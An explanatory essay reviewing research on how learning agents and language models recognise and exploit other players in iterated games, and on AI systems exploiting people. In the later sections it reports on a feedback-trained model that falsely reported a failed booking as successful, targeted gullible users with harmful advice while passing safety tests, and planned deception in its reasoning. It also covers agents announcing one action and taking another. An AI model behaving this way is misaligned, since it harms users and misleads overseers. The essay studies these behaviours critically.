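COALA-PG is a method of assigning credit, developed to train recurrent neural networks that remember up to 20 successive games of ten rounds each. The networks play against naive learners, which update on a batch of parallel games. With 16 games in a batch, a single move has only a small effect on the learner's next update, but that update changes the learner's play in all 16 games. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, so the benefit of steering has too little influence on training. COALA-PG corrects the weights.

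Agents trained this way against naive learners seldom defected in the early games, then exploited the learners towards the end. In a mixed group, where three in four partners were naive, the learning-aware agents cooperated with each other. Groups trained with M-FOS's weights fell into mutual defection. (Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation with M-FOS, but with simple tables of probabilities and exact payoffs.)

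The method also worked in a small video game where players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. COALA-PG agents led naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less often. These partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods. As with LOLA, the naive learner did better when steered into an unequal bargain than when its partner didn't steer it at all.

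### One policy for different partners

Most of these agents extort naive learners and cooperate with their equals without recognising which kind of partner they face. LOLA applies the same update to every opponent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes M-FOS as two algorithms, one trained against naive learners and one trained against copies of itself. In the simple games, M-FOS also sees its opponent's strategy directly, so it doesn't have to infer it from the opponent's moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each opponent. The five-probability agents cannot record whom they are facing, so they apply the same rule to every partner.

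Meulemans and colleagues' recurrent networks could tell exploitable opponents from retaliatory ones. Nobody told them which partners were naive, so an agent in the mixed group had to infer this from play. But the main extortion results come from agents trained only against naive learners, while the main cooperation results come from agents trained in the mixed group, so these results are weaker evidence that a single trained agent does both.

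Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained recurrent networks on games of 100 rounds. The partner was another network in training in half the games, and a fixed rule with five randomly chosen probabilities in the other half. The networks came to cooperate with each other even though they saw only the moves and payoffs and had no separate class of naive learners to practise on.

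The explanation is that a network can learn in two ways. Training changes its weights over many games, but a trained network can also adapt within a game, with its weights fixed, by responding to what has happened so far. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately:

1. They trained a network only against fixed rules. When it then met particular rules, it found the best response to each during the game.
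2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

Adapting within a game thus takes the place of the naive learner's updates. The ability that lets a network find and exploit weak partners also lets another network steer it. In the third step, networks trained with a method that predicts how the game will continue became cooperative. Those trained with a standard reinforcement learning method began to cooperate, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

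Partway through training in the mixed group, the same network treated its two kinds of partner differently. With another network, it first tried to extort, and cooperation then rose. With a fixed rule that didn't behave much like tit-for-tat, it mostly defected. A single policy therefore infers from play whether its partner will punish defection, and acts accordingly.

This was usually the right choice given the fixed rules in the group. Cooperating with a rule that responds only to the other player's last move is worthwhile only if the rule is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Only one in eight such rules chosen at random meets that condition. The networks therefore learned in a population where a selfish player had no reason to cooperate with most fixed partners, and few of those partners resembled either an unconditional cooperator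 or grim trigger.

When Weis and colleagues told the networks whom they were playing, the networks learned to defect on each other instead of cooperating. Before the first move, each network received either the exact probabilities of a partner that followed fixed rules or a signal that its partner was another network. It could then play well against the fixed rules without adapting during the game, so its partner had no adaptation to steer. Networks trained without any fixed-rule partners also learned to defect on each other.

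## Language models that infer whom they are playing

The networks that Weis and colleagues trained could infer a partner's type from moves and payoffs alone, but only after long practice at the game. A language model can start without practice. Its training text includes decades of writing about tit-for-tat, and it can reason in words before each move. Researchers can read that reasoning, and they can interrupt an open model partway through and prompt it to identify its opponent's type. This lets them check separately whether a model recognises a harmless opponent and whether it takes advantage of one.

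### Reading out a belief about the opponent

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player.

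In each round, the prompt listed the usual payoffs and up to ten of the most recent rounds, and stated a 70 percent chance of another round. The prompt instructed the model to consider the opponent's likely action and which action best served the model's own long-run interest. The model was told that the opponent was "fixed", but not which rule it followed.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked the model's view of its opponent like this:

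1. They split the model's reasoning for each round into sentences.
2. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked a multiple-choice question: either which of the five types the opponent was, or whether to cooperate or defect.
3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer.

The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it.

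| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Unconditional defector | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random player | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning made the best move much more likely against four of the opponents and halved its probability against tit-for-tat.

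The model could play well against an opponent without identifying it. It recognised the random player only a quarter of the time but nearly always made the best move against it, because the best move is to defect and the model leaned towards defection when it was unsure. The 88 percent for grim trigger also overstates how well the model played. Once the model has provoked a grim player, defection is the best reply for the rest of the game, so it can make the best move in most rounds even after a damaging early mistake.

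Recognition and exploitation went together when the model played an unconditional cooperator. In one game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues show in full, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in every remaining round. The model couldn't have learned from seven rounds of mutual cooperation that the opponent was harmless, so its first defection worked as a probe, whatever the reason for it. In round 14 of a game against the same type of opponent, the belief readout wavered while the model went over the history. It settled about halfway through the reasoning, when the model noted that the opponent had cooperated "regardless of my choice", which is the evidence that separates an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator. Within about five sentences, the probability of defecting had risen sharply, and it stayed high.

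The averages over all 50 games show the same progression. The probability the model assigned to the correct type rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten and 1.0 in the last ten. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.92 and then 0.98.

The question supplies the five labels, so the readout shows which label the model would choose if asked, and the model might not have been thinking in those terms. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that, for every opponent, changes in the belief readout tended to come before changes in the action readout. In the round 14 example, deleting the sentence in which the model first noticed the opponent's pattern also changed its predictions for later sentences. They conclude that beliefs guide the decision but are not its only cause. They haven't yet tried changing a belief directly to see whether the action changes too.

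### How tit-for-tat came to look like a constant defector

Against tit-for-tat, the model's probability of defecting also rose, from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, while the probability it assigned to the correct opponent type fell from 0.56 to 0.43. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an unconditional defector as mutual defections accumulated in the history.

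The model produced much of this misleading evidence itself. When it defected, tit-for-tat defected in the next round, and if the model defected again in that round, the result was mutual defection. Continued mutual defection looks the same as play against an unconditional defector. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1, which an unconditional defector never does, but from round 12 onwards the ten-round history no longer included that round.

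A history of nothing but mutual defection fits tit-for-tat, an unconditional defector and a provoked grim player equally well. As with mutual cooperation, the agent has to change its own move to learn which type it faces. Suppose it cooperates once, then defects in the next round while it watches the reply. If the opponent cooperated in that second round, the agent cooperates from then on, and otherwise it keeps defecting. With a 70 percent chance of another round, this test earns an average of 6.9 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. Against either of the other types, it earns 1 point less than continuing to defect. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 22 percent.

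The short history explains only some of the errors. In 94.6 percent of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with a wrong identification, the model had reached the right answer earlier in that round's reasoning and then abandoned that answer. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trace one such reversal in round 10 of a game, when the prompt still showed every earlier round. The model rated tit-for-tat as almost certain from about the 50th sentence of its reasoning to the 67th. It then went back to its own defection in round 3 and, within eight sentences, rejected the correct answer.

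Long reasoning seems to have contributed to this. With ambiguous opponents, the model used up to half of its reasoning to repeat the history and backtrack, and left other calculations until late. Against tit-for-tat, its belief typically settled 88 percent of the way through the reasoning, compared with 40 percent against the unconditional cooperator. Its reasoning also showed less confusion as the rounds went on, whether or not its belief was right, so it seldom reconsidered a wrong one.

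With the stated 70 percent chance that the game continues, the expected payoff against tit-for-tat is 10 points for cooperating, 9.8 for alternating between defection and cooperation, and 7.3 for always defecting. The table also includes the other cooperative types and the prober described earlier, which defects once and then adapts to the reply.

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect once, then adapt |
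|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

An early defection against tit-for-tat therefore loses only 0.1 points if the agent then returns to cooperating. Nearly all of the 2.7-point loss comes from not returning to cooperation. The model's early defections quickly revealed whether an opponent would retaliate, but it often kept defecting when one did.

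Against this mix of opponents, though, the model had little to gain by ceasing to defect. If the three cooperative types are equally common, always defecting and probing both average 10.4 points. When the unconditional defector and the random player are included, always defecting averages 8.9 points against the five opponents, and always cooperating averages 7. A player who knew every type in advance would average 10. Defecting when in doubt was therefore reasonable given what the model had been told, so the experiment is a better test of whether the model could identify its opponents than of whether misjudging them lost it points.

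The games were much longer than the prompt implied. If the continuation probability had really been 70 percent, only about one game in 31,000 would have reached round 30. Over 30 rounds, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 90 points and always defecting earns 34, so the same mistake lost many more points in these longer games.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas the model never wrote down, using the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is inclined to produce later. They divided each round's reasoning into 40 parts. The lens detected words about punishment and retaliation in about 70 percent of the parts against tit-for-tat and 68 percent against grim trigger, compared with 59 percent against the unconditional cooperator and 56 percent against the unconditional defector. In 71 percent of rounds, the lens detected such words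 but the written reasoning contained none.

The model's activity thus partly separated retaliators from opponents that never react, even though its answers about them were often wrong. But the random player, which doesn't punish, had the highest figure, at 74 percent, so the signal may reflect how unpredictable an opponent seems as much as whether it retaliates.

### Playing styles in a field without harmless players

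Payne and Alloui-Cros had earlier put language models into tournaments with classic strategies. All but the last began with 24 players, two copies of each of ten programs and two language models. Over five phases, high scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them. The first tournaments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and later ones used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the last tournament, they added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, kept only two of the programs and began with four copies of each program and model. The prompt contained the payoffs, the chance of the match ending, the history with the current opponent and an instruction to maximise total score.

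| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI's | Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63% | 81% | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | – |
| Mostly language models, 10% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and adaptable and the OpenAI models as too trusting. They found Claude the most willing to restore cooperation, whether it had been exploited or had exploited its opponent.

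Gemini and GPT-4o mini differed most in the tournament where matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, but that difference is weak evidence of how well they recognised opponents. In matches that short, constant defection is a best reply to all five standard strategies. Gemini needed only to notice that the match was likely to end, and GPT-4o mini didn't act on this.

None of the ten programs was an unconditional cooperator, so the tournaments couldn't show directly whether any model would identify one. The closest opponent was another language model, GPT-4o mini, in the shortest matches. Gemini defected against it there, but Gemini was defecting against almost every opponent.

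Some evidence suggests that Gemini was poor at recognising retaliators. In the tournaments where each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21.9 points a match against grim trigger. Constant cooperation would have earned about 29 in a match of average length. The size of the shortfall is very uncertain because there were only 20 matches, and their lengths were random.

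In one game against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, Gemini defected in round 4. It explained that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and so seemed likely to defect again. But this program always opens with cooperation and never defects unless its opponent has just done so, so its defections in rounds 2 and 3 must have been replies to Gemini's own in rounds 1 and 2. Gemini treated the retaliation as a sign of what the opponent was like, the same error that Tirapongprasert and colleagues later found in a different model.

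Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the high cooperation in the last tournament as evidence that Gemini recognised opponents capable of reciprocity and punishment. A simpler possibility is that Gemini mostly copied its opponent's last move, which would make it cooperate more without recognising anything, because the other language models cooperated about 96 percent of the time.

Each tournament also ran only once, so a strategy could easily have gained or lost a copy or two by luck. The cooperation rates are more reliable because they come from nearly 32,000 decisions in total. All the models were small, however, and their makers have since replaced them.

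### Newer models against thirteen fixed strategies

Playing styles differed between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games involved cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In those ten, the models' opponents included 13 fixed strategies, and the smaller models also played one another. Games usually lasted ten rounds, and the models had this information from the start.

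Among the small OpenAI models, average cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's fast, inexpensive Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These changes reversed the contrast Payne and Alloui-Cros had drawn between a ruthless Gemini and a trusting OpenAI model. Cooperation did not fall as far among larger OpenAI models, and GPT-5.4 still cooperated 48 percent of the time.

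Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected in the previous round. The figures combine all ten cooperation games and all opponents.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
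| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the models clearly responded to the opponent's last move. Llama 3.3 70B responded in the wrong direction, so an opponent could get more cooperation from it by defecting. But a model can react to the last move without being able to tell a harmless opponent from a retaliatory one.

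Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they hardly ever cooperated after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. The two strategies differ in how they treat an opponent who has gone back to cooperating, and these figures don't measure that separately.

Frontier Claude models cooperated with the unconditional cooperator in every round, though each model faced that opponent only once in the standard prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini almost always defected against every opponent. The table shows what these strategies and two others would earn over ten rounds.

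| Way of playing | Points against an unconditional cooperator | Points against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 32 |
| Defect once, then adapt, and defect in the last round | 48 | 31 | 39.5 |

A constant defector does extremely well against the harmless opponent without identifying it. It also defects against tit-for-tat, and there it earns less than half of what it could have. A player that never defects first treats both opponents alike too. In an even mix of the two opponents, only a player that identifies which one it faces makes use of the difference between them.

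The final round gives better evidence about willingness to exploit. No opponent can retaliate after round 10, and the models knew this in advance without having to infer it from play.

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0% |
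| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |

For the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1, cooperation evidently depended on whether another round would follow. They defected at the first opportunity that was certain to have no consequences, but two of the Claude models did not. Affonso suggests that those two value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not apply end-of-game reasoning to such choices. The rates also include games against opponents that had defected all along, and a model might refuse to cooperate with them in any round. Each of these models played only 56 to 90 cooperation games, although a fall from 54 percent to zero is too large to be due to chance.

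### Generous and extortionate partners

The SODE tests by Jung and colleagues scored models on how much more they cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. Full cooperation earned the most against all four programs, so a high score doesn't mean a model is good at finding opponents to exploit. It might not even mean the model had formed a view of its opponent, since extortionate programs defect more often and a player that only copies its opponent's last move will cooperate with them less.

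A second SODE measure makes this simpler explanation more likely. It compares how often a model cooperated after mutual cooperation with how often it cooperated after the program exploited it.

| Model | More cooperation with generous programs (percentage points) | More cooperation after mutual cooperation than after exploitation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 33 | 47 |
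| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −28 |

The five models rank in the same order on both measures, so their reactions to the previous round could explain much of the difference in how they treated the two kinds of program.

Jung and colleagues' examples of Qwen's reasoning also show how a model can ignore retaliation altogether. In round 3 of one game, Qwen assigned the opponent a probability *p* of cooperating, calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, and chose to defect. The algebra is correct for a single round, but it holds *p* constant whatever Qwen does. This assumes that the opponent can't respond, which makes every opponent look safe to exploit. In round 14, Qwen estimated *p* at about one half from the history and reached the same conclusion. DOWNING, in Axelrod's tournaments, at least kept separate estimates of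 how opponents behaved after it cooperated and after it defected.

In another set of tests, Jung and colleagues gave the models information about each opponent instead of having them learn it through play. Each trial was a single round against a stranger with a public score from −5 to +5 and a short record of past moves consistent with that score. The model was told either that its choice would go on its own public record or that the choice would stay private. In a private single round, a selfish player does best by defecting, whoever the stranger is.

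Nevertheless, the models were usually more likely to cooperate with strangers who had a record of cooperation. Across public and private trials combined, reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers. The difference was 37 points for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

The one exception was that, in private trials, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against strangers with the top score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues think the models may tend to exploit very trustworthy partners when nobody is watching. That would be a striking example of targeting, but they call the deviation small, and the 1,000 trials provide only about 45 for each combination of score and visibility.

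They also ran small societies of five copies of the same model. In some, two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating and to answer defections only mildly and briefly. When these persistent cooperators were present, the other members cooperated about 9 percentage points more among the reasoning models and about 10 points less among the instruction-tuned models. The increase resembles what Weber and Murnighan found with people. The decrease could be free riding, but the members couldn't recognise a partner from one match to the next, and the averages don't show whether they defected on the persistent cooperators in particular.

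### Exploitation without recognition

A model can lose heavily to other models that haven't recognised anything about it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five for ten rounds of various games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement.

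The largest differences came in the diner's dilemma, in which five players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each player gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A player who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 points whatever the others order, and each of the other four loses 1.2.

| Group | Lone player's average | Average for each of the other four |
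|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

These results are from games in which the lone player announced its choice first. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, scoring 0.23 points among GPT models and −0.10 among Claude models. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models treated announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, as if their announcements were binding, while GPT and Claude ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced.

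The payoffs suggest that the four players in the majority always ordered the expensive dish. If they did, Llama would get 2 points in a round for ordering it too and −1.8 for ordering the cheap one. Its average of 0.82 would then mean that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds, and the others should average 2.37 points, which is the reported figure. The same calculation for the Claude group gives 52 percent and 2.62 points, which also matches.

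GPT and Claude ordered the expensive dish practically every time against Llama, just as they did against each other. They earned more at Llama's expense because it sometimes cooperated, so they exploited it without targeting it or needing to identify it as the weak player. The gap was there from the first round, before any model could have learned from experience, and lasted through all ten. The effect was moderate in a public goods game and small in three others.

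### What the instructions asked for

Most of these experiments gave the model a selfish goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for the highest total score, as did Jung and colleagues. Shi and colleagues told each agent to "maximize" its outcome, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked what would serve its long-run interest. Given such a goal, exploiting an unconditional cooperator is the right strategy. A model that does so shows that it can work out this strategy and follow instructions, but not that it would exploit anyone without being given a selfish goal.

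Affonso gave the models the rules and the history and asked for a choice, with no separate system prompt setting a goal. He had planned to compare different goals but didn't do so at scale. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved very differently in his study than in the one by Shi and colleagues. With Affonso's prompts, it cooperated in the first round of every cooperation game, including a version of the diner's dilemma. In Shi and colleagues' groups that mixed Claude with GPT, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten.

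The instruction to maximise may explain some of that change. But the two versions of the diner's dilemma had different payoffs, and only Shi and colleagues' version had public announcements, so comparing them can't isolate the instruction's effect.

Asking for a high score also doesn't always push a model towards defection. Jung and colleagues asked for the highest total throughout, and Qwen cooperated more with the generous programs only when reminded to look beyond the current round. To maximize its total, a model that takes retaliation into account would cooperate with tit-for-tat and exploit an unconditional cooperator, while one that ignores retaliation would defect on both.

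A model that cooperates with a harmless opponent is harder to interpret. The Claude models that cooperated in every round with Affonso's unconditional cooperator never saw how it would respond to a defection, so they could not learn from play that it was harmless. They might have exploited it if they had known, or they might have known what to test for and chosen not to. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could show a model a history in which the opponent kept cooperating after several defections, ask the model to predict the opponent's next move, and compare the model's own moves with and without an instruction to maximise its score.

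## Evidence of AI systems exploiting people, and of the reverse

In Shi and colleagues' restaurant game, Llama lost points to GPT and Claude even though they played the same way against everybody. Evidence that an AI system has profited at a person's expense can be just as ambiguous, because it may show any of three things:

- The weaker party did worse. A skilled bargainer gets better prices from poor bargainers even if it makes everybody the same opening offer.
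- The system treated a party worse because it had recognised that party as exploitable. To show this, a researcher has to vary how exploitable the other party is, keep everything else the same, and find that the system's behaviour changes.
- The system sought exploitable parties out. It can do this only if it has a choice of partners, and it has to pick the exploitable ones more often than chance or price would explain.

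Only the last two are targeting.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to influence people's decisions. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than volunteers can provide, so these programs practised on a simulated person:

1. The researchers fitted a small recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each person's next choice.
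2. They froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or earned, and received a reward for producing the behaviour the researchers had specified.
3. They tested the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked each person's choices, so the adversary could adapt to the individual.

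| Task | People behind the model | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | When each square would pay | People chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one image but not another | 770 | 139 | The order of the images | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Ten-round trust game | 232 | 209 and 155 | How much to repay | Higher earnings, or a smaller gap, depending on the goal |

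In the first task, the adversary had to make exactly 25 rewards available on each square, so it couldn't simply reward one square and never the other. It rewarded its target square until the person chose it consistently. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square and would probably miss them. The adversary neither gained nor lost money, so it was steering people's choices but not yet exploiting them.

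In the second task, the adversary received no information about the person it was facing, so it could not single anybody out. It scheduled more of the rare images towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. The extra errors therefore came from a weakness that people share.

The trust game is the closest to the games in earlier sections. In each round the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some or all of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. The person gains by sending units only if the adversary returns more than a third of the tripled amount. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and another to make the two players' totals equal.

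People in this game can retaliate by investing less, and they did invest more after a generous repayment. The maximising adversary treated them much as the shapers described earlier treated naive learners. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round, when the person could no longer respond. It earned significantly more than either the fair adversary or a partner that repaid at random. The fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did, so the same method can also be used to make earnings more equal.

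The maximising adversary also offered different terms to different people. It could return as much as 75 percent of the tripled amount to someone who invested only a fifth of the money in an early round, to encourage them to invest more. Reluctant investors could therefore get better terms than trusting ones. This resembles targeting, but the adversary was responding to investments as they came in, and the experiment didn't compare people known in advance to be more or less exploitable.

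Each adversary did better against the kind of learner it was trained on. Simple Q-learners picked the target square 73.4 percent of the time against the adversary trained on Q-learners, but 55.2 percent against the one trained on people's choices. The simulated person picked it 76.4 percent of the time against the adversary trained on people's choices, but 58.1 percent against the one trained on Q-learners. Each adversary trained on people's choices also needed records of hundreds of people doing the same task, and did slightly worse with real people than with simulated ones. The researchers set the goal and assigned the participants, so the adversary could not seek out people to exploit.

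### Different advice for susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models only to earn good ratings, with no instruction to exploit anyone. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

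When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned within a few cycles to give them. In one test, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure earned poor ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to use drugs, steal or become violent.

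Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone seeking therapy would reward such advice, so they split the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice and were described as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave appropriately with the rest. It did so even when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so it could rely on other cues.

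This is the clearest evidence in these studies of an AI system treating people worse because it has recognised them as exploitable. The model's situation also resembles the choice between a harmless opponent and a retaliatory one, because a user who rates harmful advice poorly lowers the model's reward, whether or not they mean to punish it, while a gameable user rewards the advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 1 point with a gameable user and lowers it by 1 point with anyone else. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone harmful replies loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation. A model that gives them only to gameable users gains an average of 0.02 points, and this gain stays positive however small the group is.

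A model can also gain with imperfect recognition. If it identifies 90 percent of the gameable users, it gains as long as it mistakes fewer than about 1.8 percent of the others for gameable. The prober described earlier needed at least 3.7 percent of its opponents to be harmless, because it had to provoke tit-for-tat players in order to find the harmless ones. A chatbot that can recognize gameable users from cues in their background doesn't have to provoke anyone to find them.

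The same reasoning suggests this is less likely to happen with the paid raters who evaluate a model's answers during training. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually knows nothing about these raters, so it can learn tricks that work on them on average but can't tailor them to an individual. Feedback from users, by contrast, comes with information about the user.

Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as the original model. The tests don't reproduce the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

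- They mixed safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved scores on the safety tests.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of making one.

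Williams and colleagues also let a model trained with 10 percent gameable users reason privately before it replied, and showed it the same user with different character traits. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while planning to manipulate or deceive them. This suggests that the model could connect a person's traits with how it treated them. But they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

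All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the difference between the groups into the background information, so the experiment can't show how common gameable users are or how reliably a chatbot would recognise real ones. The model couldn't choose its users, so it had no way to seek out susceptible ones. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one model.

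### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could choose whom to deal with. In December 2025, the company set up a marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's answers became instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

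Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants later exchanged the actual goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The random assignment means that the differences below are unlikely to reflect what kind of person had which agent. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference.)

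| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

On these estimates, an Opus seller would get $5.13 more for an item from a Haiku buyer than a Haiku seller would get from an Opus buyer. That is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so much of it is probably due to the two groups buying different items.

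The participants with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The prices show unequal ability, but they don't show that Opus recognised weaker agents or treated them differently. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers had bid for it. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. Of the $30 difference in sale price, $20 was already present in the asking prices, before either seller had dealt with a buyer.

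Because agents could choose their partners, an experiment like this could also test whether stronger agents seek out weaker ones. A researcher could count how often Opus agents approached Haiku agents, which represented about half of the people in the mixed markets. The count would have to allow for asking prices, because if Haiku tends to ask for less, a buyer looking for bargains will end up with Haiku sellers without recognising them as weaker. Anthropic warns that agents didn't make deals at random, and that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

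Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a larger study of the same question, in which Yale researchers compared five leading models to see which came out ahead and why. Yale's announcement didn't name the models or the winner. Such a ranking measures bargaining ability, and a model could come first by driving the same hard bargain with every opponent.

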